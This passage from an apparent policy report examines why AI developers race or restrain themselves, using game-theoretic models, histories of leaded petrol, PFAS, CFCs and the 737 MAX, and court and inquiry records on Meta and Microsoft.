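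These results depend on the strong assumptions that one team wins a single prize, each team chooses its safety level once, and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. They also assume that precautions always slow a team down and that customers, courts and regulators play no part. In the actual market, several leaders have overtaken one another within weeks or months, so being first has not yet been decisive. A developer can also sell reliability, so some safety work can help it compete.

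*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), one of several richer models economists produced that year, describes firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, all of them keep racing even though achieving AGI has become a bad bet. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026). This could explain how an executive can sincerely warn about AI, and ask for rules that would slow every company, while investing billions in it.

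Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two reasons for racing. Each lab bears only part of the risk that its speed creates for all labs, and each gains a better chance of the commercial prize by arriving early. Gan calculates how much a month's delay must reduce the risk before a lab accepts it:

required reduction = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Here *N* is the number of labs and *r* the monthly discount rate, 0.25%. *κ* measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. In Gan's main example, with *κ* at 0.075 and *π* at one half, each of three racing labs demands an 8.3% reduction in risk for each month of delay. If the labs chose one speed together to maximise their joint value, they would accept a month's delay for a 0.25% reduction. When they race, the labs take 18 months to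 go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. At the joint speed, they take 69 months and the chance is 6%. If only one lab slows to that speed, it achieves 27% of the reduction in risk.

Gan took the 75% starting risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so it is not evidence of how dangerous AI is. With a starting risk of 25%, the common rule still lowers the risk to about 4%. There is some reason to doubt the size of the effect, since it requires labs to cut capability research to 0.06% of their compute and the model leaves out revenue from customers. The finding about one lab holding back alone is more relevant to self-regulation, because a safety framework usually binds only the company that wrote it.

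There is a little experimental evidence that people behave this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose unsafe development more often when they were behind or when their opponent had just chosen it. Their general willingness to take risks mattered less. These patterns come from exploratory analyses, and the participants, unlike companies, had no boards, lawyers or safety teams. The result makes the mechanism plausible, but the experiment did not measure it in companies.

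### When rivals hold back

Firms that share a danger sometimes have reason to slow down together. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety, a disaster may end both firms' profits. Both firms race if the danger is low. If it is high, mutual restraint is stable and an unconditional race is not. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

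The hazard levels that separate racing from restraint fall as safety research speeds up. Let *g* be the speed of safety research as a fraction of the fastest possible development, *α* the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. Racing is stable and restraint is not when the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), and racing stops being stable above (1 − *g*)*α*. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and safety research at half speed, these limits are 0.5 and 1. At nine-tenths speed they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Firms facing a constant hazard of 0.3 would therefore race in the first case and show restraint in the second.

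In this model, the firms weigh only the danger to themselves. The risk of a disaster that killed many people but left both companies profitable would not make either slow down, unless its owners cared about the victims or a court would make it pay. The firms are therefore more likely to guard against disasters that would destroy the industry than against those it would survive.

Restraint is also harder to sustain when companies hide their most advanced models, because the longer a firm can develop in secret, the bigger its lead when its rival finds out. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside the labs as a remedy. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, more information increases the danger, because teams choose only once and can use it only to decide how hard to compete. Firms that choose repeatedly can also use information to reward restraint and respond to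 a breach. AI developers are closer to this second case, since they release new models every few months.

In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the outcome also depends on how much the firms trust each other, because each suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may stop at once or never stop, and faster detection can make things worse for a while because each firm would then rather wait until it has confirmed that the other has stopped.

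*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes what helps AI companies cooperate. A company is more likely to take costly precautions if it trusts the others to do the same, if all of them gain a lot from cooperating, and if all suffer when none cooperate. It also helps if a company loses little by being the only one to cooperate and gains little by being the only one to cheat. According to the summary of this argument in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), without these conditions every company invests less in safety than it would like and still ends up in about the same competitive position. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether racing benefits even a selfish actor, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race.

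Competition can also make firms too slow to release technology. In the model of Choi and colleagues, two developers with similar technology can learn from each other's releases, so each may wait for the other to take the risk of going first. They race instead when being first brings a large advantage, and they become more likely to wait as the chance that the technology is unsafe rises.

### Reputation, small groups and the threat of law

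Other models concern pressure from the public and the state. When outsiders can't easily tell a careful firm from a careless one, an accident at one firm damages them all. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) found this effect in the share prices of chemical companies. Each firm therefore has a stake in its rivals' safety and a reason to support common standards. But an industry can repair its reputation without becoming safer, and a careless member benefits from the reputation that the others maintain. Frontier AI companies also have well-known brands, so customers might respond to an accident at one company by switching to a competitor, which would profit from it.

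Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why small groups can provide something that benefits all their members more easily than large groups can. Suppose a shared testing laboratory costs $100 million a year and is worth $400 million to the industry. Among 100 equal firms, each gains $4 million and would rather let others pay. Among five equal firms, each gains $80 million, so no firm would pay for it alone, but two could split the cost and both profit. If one firm has 40% of the industry, it gains $160 million and might pay for the whole laboratory. Small groups can also see more easily who has not contributed.

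*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) argues that firms can restrain themselves to prevent a stricter law. Suppose such a law is worth $100 million to citizens, but campaigning for it would cost them $30 million in time and money. If firms voluntarily provide $70 million worth of protection, citizens have no reason to campaign. They are no worse off than if they had campaigned and won, and the firms avoid the stricter law. The more campaigning costs, the less protection firms need to offer. If it cost $90 million, $10 million worth of protection would be enough.

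This is a fairly favourable view of self-regulation, but it depends on citizens being able to see what firms are doing and on firms not reversing it later. A factory that has installed a filter will probably keep it, whereas an AI company can quickly rewrite its safety framework, perhaps after the bill it was worried about has failed.

### What concentration changes

In the race models, risk is mostly lower with fewer labs, but the benefit is limited. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 81% with four or five racing labs, 75% with three and 53% with two. With three labs under a common rule it is 6%, so getting competitors to agree reduces risk far more than reducing their number. Gan assumes that the number of labs does not change the industry's total hazard for a given research effort. If each lab instead adds its own fixed hazard, individual labs may become more cautious as their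 number grows, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

Firms that can't pay for all the harm they might cause have too little incentive to prevent it, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. Concentration helps with this problem if it puts AI in the hands of companies that can pay for large accidents. It also makes agreement among companies easier because, as Mancur Olson argued, small groups can cooperate more easily than large ones.

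But the same reasons make it easier for a few companies to lobby against a law or to fix prices. Millions of people who each face a small risk from AI are the sort of large group that Olson expected to organise badly. According to Lawfare, people in Congress and the private sector often cite a race with China as a reason to regulate domestic AI companies lightly. If they succeed, the threat of law weakens further, and the companies have less reason to pre-empt it. Citizens also find it harder to learn whether a campaign is worthwhile when a few developers hold most of the information about their models and publish less of it than they used to.

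When a few companies dominate an industry, they can organise self-regulation more easily, but they can also more easily avoid it. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether someone outside the industry can still inspect the companies and credibly threaten them with legislation.

### Telling the explanations apart

All of these models are internally consistent, so choosing among them requires evidence of how firms behave.

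| Explanation | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Externality | Firms protect customers better than strangers from similar harms | Equal care for both, with no law requiring it |
| Judgment-proof firms | Poorer firms take less care with similar products; risky work moves into subsidiaries with few assets | Care doesn't vary with wealth |
| Race | Safety testing shrinks when a rival is close or has just released a model | Testing time doesn't depend on rivals |
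| Mutual restraint | Rivals slow down together as the danger to them grows, and speed up after a breach | Rivals keep racing despite a visible danger to themselves |
| Shared reputation | One firm's accident hurts its rivals, which then press for common standards | Customers and investors move to the rivals |
| Small groups | A few leaders fund shared safety work, and agreements weaken as more firms enter | Few firms, but no cooperation |
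| Pre-empting law | Promises appear when bills advance and weaken when bills fail | Promises hold after the threat has gone |

Some observations fit more than one row of the table. AI companies would complain about competitive pressure if they were in a race, but a company that would have cut its safety budget anyway could also use that pressure as an excuse. New promises after a scandal could come from concern for the industry's reputation or from fear that a bill will pass. The two motives can be distinguished only if the bill fails while the public is still angry. A company worried about reputation would then keep its promises, while one that wanted to avoid the law would have little reason to.

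## Histories of earlier industries that were warned

AI companies have a short history, so much of the evidence about how firms respond to warnings comes from older industries. With leaded petrol, PFAS chemicals, CFCs and Boeing's 737 MAX, people inside the company or in contact with it warned of the danger before most of the harm occurred. Court files, official inquiries and historians' work document what the firms did next.

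### Leaded petrol

In December 1921, General Motors (GM) discovered at its laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, that tetraethyl lead prevents knocking, a fault in the way fuel burns that limits an engine's power. Lead was already a notorious industrial poison. *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005) recounts how scientists at MIT, Harvard and Yale privately warned GM about the additive. Charles Kraus, who had worked on the compound for years, called it "a creeping and malicious poison". When the US Public Health Service asked about the danger to the public, Thomas Midgley, who managed the laboratory, replied that GM had considered the problem very seriously but had no experimental data. Leaded petrol, which Midgley calculated could earn about $36 million a year, went on sale in February 1923.

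GM, DuPont and Standard Oil of New Jersey became partners in the Ethyl Corporation, which marketed the additive. By the autumn of 1924, seven workers had died at GM's and DuPont's plants. DuPont engineers visited Standard's new plant at Bayway, New Jersey, that September and found its precautions "grossly inadequate". A month later, workers there began to hallucinate and turn violent, and at least five died. (Kovarik gives five in some passages and seven in another.) Midgley told reporters that the fumes couldn't have such effects on anyone who inhaled them briefly, and blamed the victims for not following instructions. Standard's spokesman professed ignorance, though according to Kovarik's *The Ethyl conflict & the media*, he chaired the committee of company doctors investigating the earlier deaths.

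The industry also had a good deal of control over the research. The US Bureau of Mines had tested exhaust fumes on animals under a contract that let GM control the results and when they came out. The bureau published its report during the scandal and called the danger of lead building up in the streets "seemingly remote". Alice Hamilton, an expert on industrial disease at Harvard, was among those who criticized the study. The bureau had kept the cages well ventilated and prevented lead dust from accumulating.

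New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded petrol, and the Surgeon General called a conference in Washington for 20 May 1925. The US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) lists Charles Kettering, GM's head of research, as the first speaker after the government officials. Kettering and Midgley had found other additives that worked, but lead was cheap, at about a penny per gallon of petrol. The companies' main defence was nevertheless that no alternative existed.

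The conference asked for an expert committee to report "if possible by January 1 next", according to *Report of Committee of Seven Recognized Authorities Appointed by the Surgeon General* (Howell, Chesney and colleagues, 1926). The committee had about seven months to assess a poison that builds up in the body over years. It found no immediate danger to the public but called for further study. Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical consultant, wrote in a 1928 article that the studies would continue at the industry's expense, under the supervision of the Public Health Service, according to *The Secret History of Lead*, an investigation published by The Nation (2000). Kehoe later became what *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998) calls the lead industry's "designated spokesman".

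Leaded petrol began to disappear in the United States only in the 1970s, partly because lead ruins catalytic converters, the devices that clean a car's exhaust. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also ordered reductions on health grounds, and the industry fought that order up to the Supreme Court and lost, according to the Oxford Lead Symposium. Leaded petrol had largely left the American market by 1986. Europe phased it out between 1998 and 2005, according to Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*. The Nation estimates that about 68 million young American children had toxic exposures to lead from petrol between 1927 and 1987, but this figure doesn't show how many became ill.

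### PFAS chemicals

PFAS are synthetic chemicals that hardly break down in nature. Companies have used them since the 1940s in products such as non-stick pans and stain-resistant fabrics. In *The Devil they Knew*, Gaber, Bero and Woodruff (2023) studied internal documents from 3M and DuPont, the leading manufacturers, and found that the companies knew by 1970 that PFAS were "highly toxic when inhaled and moderately toxic when ingested".

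By 1981, DuPont had moved women of childbearing age out of any work that might expose them to C8, its name for the PFAS chemical PFOA. Gaber and colleagues regard this as a tacit admission of harm. In 1994, an internal report recommended that DuPont look into replacing C8 with something less toxic. In 2000, the company was still assuring public water utilities that its own exposure guidelines were good enough.

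Estimates of how long PFAS makers kept the danger to themselves vary, but all imply at least two decades. UCSF's *Makers of PFAS Chemicals Covered up the Dangers* quotes the study as finding that the industry had evidence of harm at least 21 years before it appeared in public findings. Elsewhere, Gaber and colleagues put the companies forty years ahead of "the public health community", while TIME (2023) dates public awareness to the late 1990s. The length of the gap depends on whether it starts with the first worrying result or with broad knowledge inside the companies, and on whose awareness marks its end.

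The public learnt of the documents mostly through lawsuits. The lawyer Robert Bilott sued DuPont on behalf of landowners named Tennant. The case, which the parties settled in 2001, established that DuPont had dumped more than 7,100 tons of sludge containing PFOA next to the Tennants' property, according to Salon (2023). In 2018, 3M settled a suit by Minnesota for $850 million, and the state's attorney general released a large set of the company's files.

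The EPA already had many of those files. Type Investigations (2018) reports that 3M handed over hundreds of documents in 2000 that it had previously withheld from the agency. In 2006, 3M paid a little over $1.5 million in penalties for this, or about $6,000 for each of 244 violations. The EPA then did nothing about the chemicals for years. Neither settlement ended the harm, because PFAS last so long that they remain in drinking water, soil and people's bodies.

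### CFCs

CFCs are non-flammable compounds that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and plastic foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned publicly that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet rays that can cause skin cancer. In response, DuPont, the largest producer, promised in 1975 to stop making CFCs if their use posed a threat to health.

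Some firms acted sooner. SC Johnson, which makes household sprays, announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs as propellants. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, as the EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993) records. In September 1987 the United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty requiring them to halve their production and imports of certain CFCs by 1998.

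In February 1988, three US senators asked DuPont to honour its 1975 promise. The company's chairman, Richard Heckert, refused on 4 March. In his letter, which Greenpeace quotes in *Du Pont*, he repeated the promise but wrote that the science did not "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". Later that month, a scientific panel reported that the ozone layer had already thinned. DuPont reversed its position three weeks after the refusal, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*, and announced "an orderly transition to the total phase-out" of CFCs. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer* notes that the company gave no date for the phase-out.

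DuPont decided to stop 13 years after its promise and six months after the treaty. American production ended in 1996. To its credit, DuPont committed to a complete phase-out when the treaty required only a 50% cut, and it changed course within weeks of seeing new evidence.

But the decision was also good business. DuPont led the development of substitutes for a product with sales of $2.7 billion a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that CFCs were becoming less profitable and that international rules offered DuPont the prospect of a better market for their replacements. It also credits the threat of domestic regulation and the political effect of the discovery of the ozone hole. It is hard to know whether DuPont would have acted on the science alone, because by 1988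 the science, the law and its profits all favoured the same decision.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify any new airliner in the United States, but it lets the manufacturer's employees do much of the checking on its behalf, since they know the aircraft best. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft had a new automatic system called MCAS, which could push its nose down if a single sensor gave a faulty reading.

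Some people at Boeing had concerns about MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software, before the aircraft entered service. The company dismissed these concerns or didn't deal with them adequately, according to AirInsight's (2020) summary of a congressional investigation. In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. Airlines kept flying the model, and less than five months later an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people and bringing the total to 346. Regulators grounded the aircraft only after the second crash.

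The investigation led to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The main factors it identifies include production pressure, a "culture of concealment" and the conflict of interest facing Boeing employees who work for the FAA, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). The committee's summary, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), also blames "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Staff of the Democratic majority wrote the report, which is some reason for caution about its tone, though they criticised the FAA about as harshly as Boeing.

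Legal supervision didn't prevent the crashes, so having a regulator isn't enough. But the supervision was weakest where the FAA relied on Boeing to check its own work, so the case doesn't support self-regulation either.

### What the cases have in common

In the chemical cases, the firms controlled much of the research. GM had a say in when a government study was published, and the lead industry then paid for most of the later studies. DuPont didn't publish its own animal and workplace studies of PFAS. Firms also tended to demand proof of harm before they would act, even though they held some of the evidence that might have provided it. CFCs are an exception, since independent scientists did the decisive work in public, and DuPont conceded much faster than the lead companies had.

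Firms also tended not to act until a law was in place or close. Ethyl's partners defended leaded petrol for about fifty years, and DuPont abandoned CFCs only after governments had signed a treaty. Laws also left some people unprotected. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* describes how DBCP, a pesticide that damaged the fertility of American factory workers, remained on sale in Latin America and elsewhere after controls at US plants had improved.

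Leaded petrol and PFAS look like textbook externalities, since much of the harm fell on workers, neighbours and children who had no say in the product. The 737 MAX does not fit that explanation. A crash kills passengers but also does enormous damage to the manufacturer, so Boeing had strong financial reasons to listen to its engineers. Investigators emphasised production pressure, which better fits a race with a competitor. The case also suggests that a firm can neglect a danger to its own business, so self-interest may not make AI developers careful about catastrophes.

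### Cases chosen by their outcome

All four cases are well known because the harm occurred. Suppose firms receive 1,000 credible warnings over a century. Whether they ignore 900 of them or only 50, historians can fill a book with the resulting disasters, and it will read much the same. Adding more disasters to the list doesn't remove this selection effect.

Internal company documents have a similar bias, because they usually become public through lawsuits. Lawsuits have opened the files of tobacco companies and, more recently, of some social media companies, but the European Environment Agency notes that most industries' files remain closed.

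The agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013, is probably the best-known collection of such histories. The first volume has 14 case studies of warnings that went unheeded. Its editors asked industry representatives for examples of governments acting on a warning that turned out to be wrong, but received none that they considered suitable. The second volume includes a few stories that are more encouraging, though the one about vinyl chloride, which is used to make PVC plastic, is mixed. Manufacturers hid early evidence that the chemical harmed workers, and publication seems to have changed their behavior. Once researchers had published evidence that it caused a rare liver cancer, the industry responded very promptly, paid for cancer tests and later complied with much stricter exposure limits.

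### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

False alarms matter for judging firms because a company that receives mostly false warnings can reasonably ignore many of them. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, from the 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases in which critics had alleged needless regulation. They counted a case as a real false alarm only if a regulator had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" (67–95%) that the risk did not exist. The table gives the number of cases under each verdict.

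| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Real risk | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Real false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three real false alarms concerned a maize disease, the safety of irradiated food and swine flu. The swine flu case shows that false alarms can cost lives. In 1976, after an outbreak among soldiers in New Jersey, the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population against an epidemic that never came. About 40 million people were vaccinated before officials suspended the programme over a possible link to a rare nerve disease, with 107 reported cases and six deaths.

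Two of the rejected allegations of false alarm concern the companies described above. In 1994, seven years after the Montreal Protocol, critics were still calling the destruction of the ozone layer a false alarm. In 2004, others listed health fears about Teflon, which DuPont had made using PFOA, as a false alarm, and Hansen and Tickner judged the evidence uncertain. The safety of a finished pan is separate from that of the factory's waste, but DuPont's files contained relevant evidence that people debating the risk in public had lacked for decades.

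In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objected that under the criteria in an earlier version of the review, a risk could count as "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. Cox said the review treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measured values, for example, and statistical associations as proven causes. In an article on the Cambridge Network website, the Scientific Alliance complained that the definition excludes any scare that didn't lead to regulation, that the confidence threshold is subjective, and that the whole volume has a political agenda. The article wrongly lists the MMR vaccine among the uncertain cases. Hansen and Tickner had classed it as an alarm that led to no regulation, and they reported that large studies had found no link to autism. They also acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

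Cox's objection is the most damaging, but the result is easy to misread even if every classification is right. Only 32 of the 88 cases ended in a clear verdict of "real" or "false", and the four false alarms are 12.5% of those. Dividing four by 88 gives 5%, but this is not the false-alarm rate, because most of the other 84 cases were not confirmed dangers. If all 11 alarms that led to no regulation were also false, the share would be 15 out of 43, or 35%. That is probably too high, since the 11 include asbestos in hair dryers. If Cox is right that some of the 28 "real" risks were merely uncertain, the 12.5% and 35% figures should both be higher.

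Mazur's *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004), which started from warnings instead of allegations, found many more false cases. It took 31 health scares from an earlier researcher's list of public controversies between 1948 and 1971 and judged them with decades of hindsight. Eighteen were valid and 13 (42%) were not, according to a review in the magazine Resources. Valid warnings came more often from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than from government officials or campaigners, while the amount of hype made no difference. This sample has its own bias because it includes only warnings that made the news.

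The two studies disagree less than their counts of false alarms (four in 88 and 13 in 31) suggest, because Mazur included false scares whether or not a regulator acted on them. Even by his count, more than half of the warnings were sound, so a firm that dismissed them all would have been wrong more often than right. Neither study measures how often firms ignore sound warnings. Measuring that would require a list of warnings drawn up before anyone knew how they turned out, and a record of what each company did.

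### How AI differs

The most obvious difference from these earlier industries is that AI developers publicly warn about the dangers of their own products. The makers of leaded petrol denied the danger in public while scientists warned them in private, and PFAS manufacturers kept much of what they knew to themselves. Several executives of leading AI companies regularly say in public that AI could cause a catastrophe.

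However, a company can warn the public about a general risk while keeping particular facts secret. The public may know that AI models can help hackers without knowing that a company's staff doubt the security of a particular model. In the older cases, the valuable information was specific, such as an animal study or an engineer's concern about MCAS. An AI company that publishes essays about catastrophic risk but keeps its worst test results private would be more candid than DuPont was about PFAS, but outsiders would still lack the evidence they needed to act.

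DuPont's 1975 promise is the closest precedent for an AI company's safety framework. It had the same "if-then" form, and DuPont itself decided whether the condition had been met. Its chairman could sincerely endorse the promise and, in the same letter, deny that it applied yet. A framework that names its tests and thresholds in advance makes this harder, provided that the company can't easily rewrite them when a model comes close to a threshold.

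Some evidence suggests that AI developers treat uncertainty differently. The lead companies and DuPont asked for proof of harm before acting, whereas the AI developers that added safeguards against biological weapons in 2025 acted because they could not rule harm out. But those safeguards still allowed the companies to release their models. The histories above concern the harder decision of whether to give up a profitable product. DuPont decided to give up CFCs while it was leading the work on substitutes, and it planned to keep selling CFCs until those were available. A frontier AI developer that withdraws its best model has only a weaker one to offer, while its competitors keep selling theirs.

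## Court records and official inquiries into today's technology firms

Courts or official investigators have examined the internal records of Google, Meta and Microsoft, which provide direct evidence of these three AI developers' past conduct. Some of the same people also remain, such as Mark Zuckerberg, who co-founded Facebook in 2004 and still runs Meta, including its AI work.

The records vary in reliability. In American lawsuits, each side can make the other hand over relevant documents, so the public sometimes sees what staff told their managers. But a plaintiff's complaint gives only one side's account, and a settlement leaves the facts undecided. Even when a civil jury decides a claim, it usually has to find only that the claim is more likely true than not.

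### Myanmar

For most users in Myanmar, Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, was much the same as the internet. *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar*, a 2018 Reuters investigation, traced the warnings the company received. In November 2013 the documentary maker Aela Callan met a senior Facebook executive to discuss hate speech against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. In 2014 a false rape accusation that spread on Facebook helped start riots in Mandalay in which two people died. In early 2015 the company had two Burmese speakers reviewing problem posts. That May, David Madden, an entrepreneur working in Myanmar, told staff at the company's headquarters that Facebook could play the part that radio had played in the Rwandan genocide.

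In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar considered 10,000 deaths a conservative estimate. Its 2018 report described Facebook as "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" and the company's response as slow and ineffective, though it had improved in the months before the report. The mission did not determine how much of the violence Facebook posts had caused, and called for an independent study. It also regretted that the company had not provided data on hate speech in Myanmar.

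Facebook commissioned its own review from Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy, and published it in November 2018. The company agreed with the review's finding that before 2018 it had not been "doing enough" to stop people from using its platform to incite violence. By the time the review was published, Facebook had removed the account of Myanmar's army chief and hired about 100 Burmese-speaking reviewers.

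The harm was foreseeable, because credible people had warned staff at headquarters more than two years before the worst violence. The company could also have hired those reviewers in 2015 at fairly low cost. It is much less clear whether they would have saved many lives, because the army planned and carried out the killings and had other ways to spread propaganda.

### A privacy order and its breach

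In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, finalised an order against Facebook for telling users they could keep information private and then sharing it. Under the 20-year order, the company had to describe its privacy practices truthfully, get users' consent before overriding their settings, and have an outside assessor check its privacy programme every two years.

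The order did not prevent the Cambridge Analytica scandal. A personality quiz on Facebook collected data from the people who installed it and from their friends, up to 87 million people, and the quiz's developer passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. In September 2015 Facebook employees asked colleagues to look into the consultancy, which one of them called "sketchy". The Guardian reported the misuse that December. Facebook asked for the data to be deleted, accepted assurances that it had been, and did not tell the affected users until 2018. Meanwhile, the accounting firm PwC, which Facebook paid to assess its privacy controls, had reported that they were working effectively in the two years to February 2017.

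In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue and 23% of its 2018 profit, for breaching the order. Among other things, the commission alleged that the company had let some apps keep collecting friends' data after announcing an end to the practice, and had used phone numbers that people gave for security to target advertising. Facebook settled without admitting the allegations. A new order required the company to set up a privacy committee on its board and Zuckerberg to personally certify compliance at regular intervals. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement, partly because it did not change the advertising business that rewarded data collection. In 2023 the FTC accused Meta of breaching the new order too. The company called the accusation a political stunt.

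A state court has since examined some of the same promises. In September 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had wilfully made 26 false statements about privacy, hate speech and misinformation, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that the statements covered more than 11 years and that the judge, Francis Mathew, found in a later order that Facebook had continued to make such promises after its employees warned that it couldn't keep them. For example, it promised after the scandal to tell users when apps had misused their data, but notified users of only two apps out of thousands.

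Mathew set the penalty at $25 billion, about $570 for each of 43.9 million violations. Meta had asked for a limit of $3.45 billion and argued that the state never showed that anyone in New Mexico had seen, relied on or been harmed by the statements. Knauth and Novak Jones (2026), in *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*, report that legal experts see a strong basis for reducing the penalty on appeal. A reduction would not by itself overturn the findings about what employees had told the company.

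These events count against both voluntary promises and weak legal supervision. From 2012 Facebook was under a federal order, with an outside assessor and penalties for violations, but the FTC took seven years to impose a penalty.

### Microsoft's stolen key

In 2023 hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into Microsoft-hosted email accounts belonging to 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel of officials and private experts, published its findings in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* in April 2024.

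When someone logs in to an email account, Microsoft's servers issue a digital pass signed with a secret key, and the email system accepts any pass with a valid signature. Anyone who has the key can forge passes and get in without a password. The hackers had a key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts. Microsoft stopped replacing such keys by hand in 2021 after a replacement caused a large outage, and it had no automatic system to replace them or warn staff about old ones. A separate flaw let the consumer key work on government accounts too. The State Department noticed the intrusion because it had paid extra for detailed activity logs.

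The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". Other large cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked, so it is hard to argue that the precautions were unknown or unaffordable. The board also criticised Microsoft's lack of candour. In September 2023 the company published a likely explanation of how the hackers got the key. It told the board in November that the explanation was inaccurate but did not correct it publicly until March 2024.

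The board mostly described neglect. *Microsoft Chose Profit Over Security, Whistleblower Says*, a 2024 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, describes something closer to an ignored warning. Andrew Harris, a former Microsoft employee, said he had spent years urging the company to fix a login weakness that Russian hackers later used against US agencies. By his account, managers resisted partly because publicising the flaw could have hurt Microsoft's chances of winning government cloud contracts.

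Microsoft's response to the board was more encouraging. It gave more customers the detailed logs at no extra charge, moved its signing keys into better-protected hardware and began replacing them automatically. It also tied part of senior executives' pay to security. Its president, Brad Smith, told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every problem the board found. The board had no power to impose fines, so a firm can evidently respond to criticism without a penalty, at least when the critic is part of a government that is also a very large customer. Most of the evidence that the changes worked comes from Microsoft, and no such panel was left to check it after the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025.

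### What Meta knew about young users

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave thousands of pages of internal research to journalists and Congress. The best-known line, from a 2019 presentation, was that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta replied that the figure covered only girls who already reported such issues. It added that on 11 of the 12 problems in one survey, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who struggled said Instagram helped than said it made things worse. These corrections are fair. The research relied on teenagers' own views of how Instagram affected them, which are weak evidence of its actual effects but better evidence that Meta had grounds to investigate.

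Later lawsuits produced more detailed documents. New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) quotes many of them:

| Date | Internal Meta material |
|---|---|
| 2018 | A report described autoplay, endless scrolling and unimportant notifications as "addictive-like" |
| June 2019 | Teenagers made up 26% of the accounts that Instagram recommended to suspected groomers |
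| May 2020 | A presentation explained that teenagers' immature brains make them "very vulnerable" to novelty and reward |
| October 2020 | An employee wrote that one recommendation feature accounted for 80% of the adult–child connections that broke the rules |
| August 2022 | 18.3% of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed signs of problematic use, and 7.4% used it at hours that probably cost them sleep |

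In 2020 Meta also ran an experiment with the survey company Nielsen to see what happened when people stopped using Facebook for a week. Those who stopped reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and comparison with others. Meta ended the project. The study became public in November 2025, when a court filing by school districts suing the company was unsealed. According to the filing, staff told a senior executive that the results were valid, and one employee compared withholding them to the conduct of tobacco companies.

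Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed. People in such a study know they have quit Facebook, and those who have read that it is bad for them may report feeling better for that reason alone. This weakness is real, but researchers usually respond to a weak study of a serious question by running a better one.

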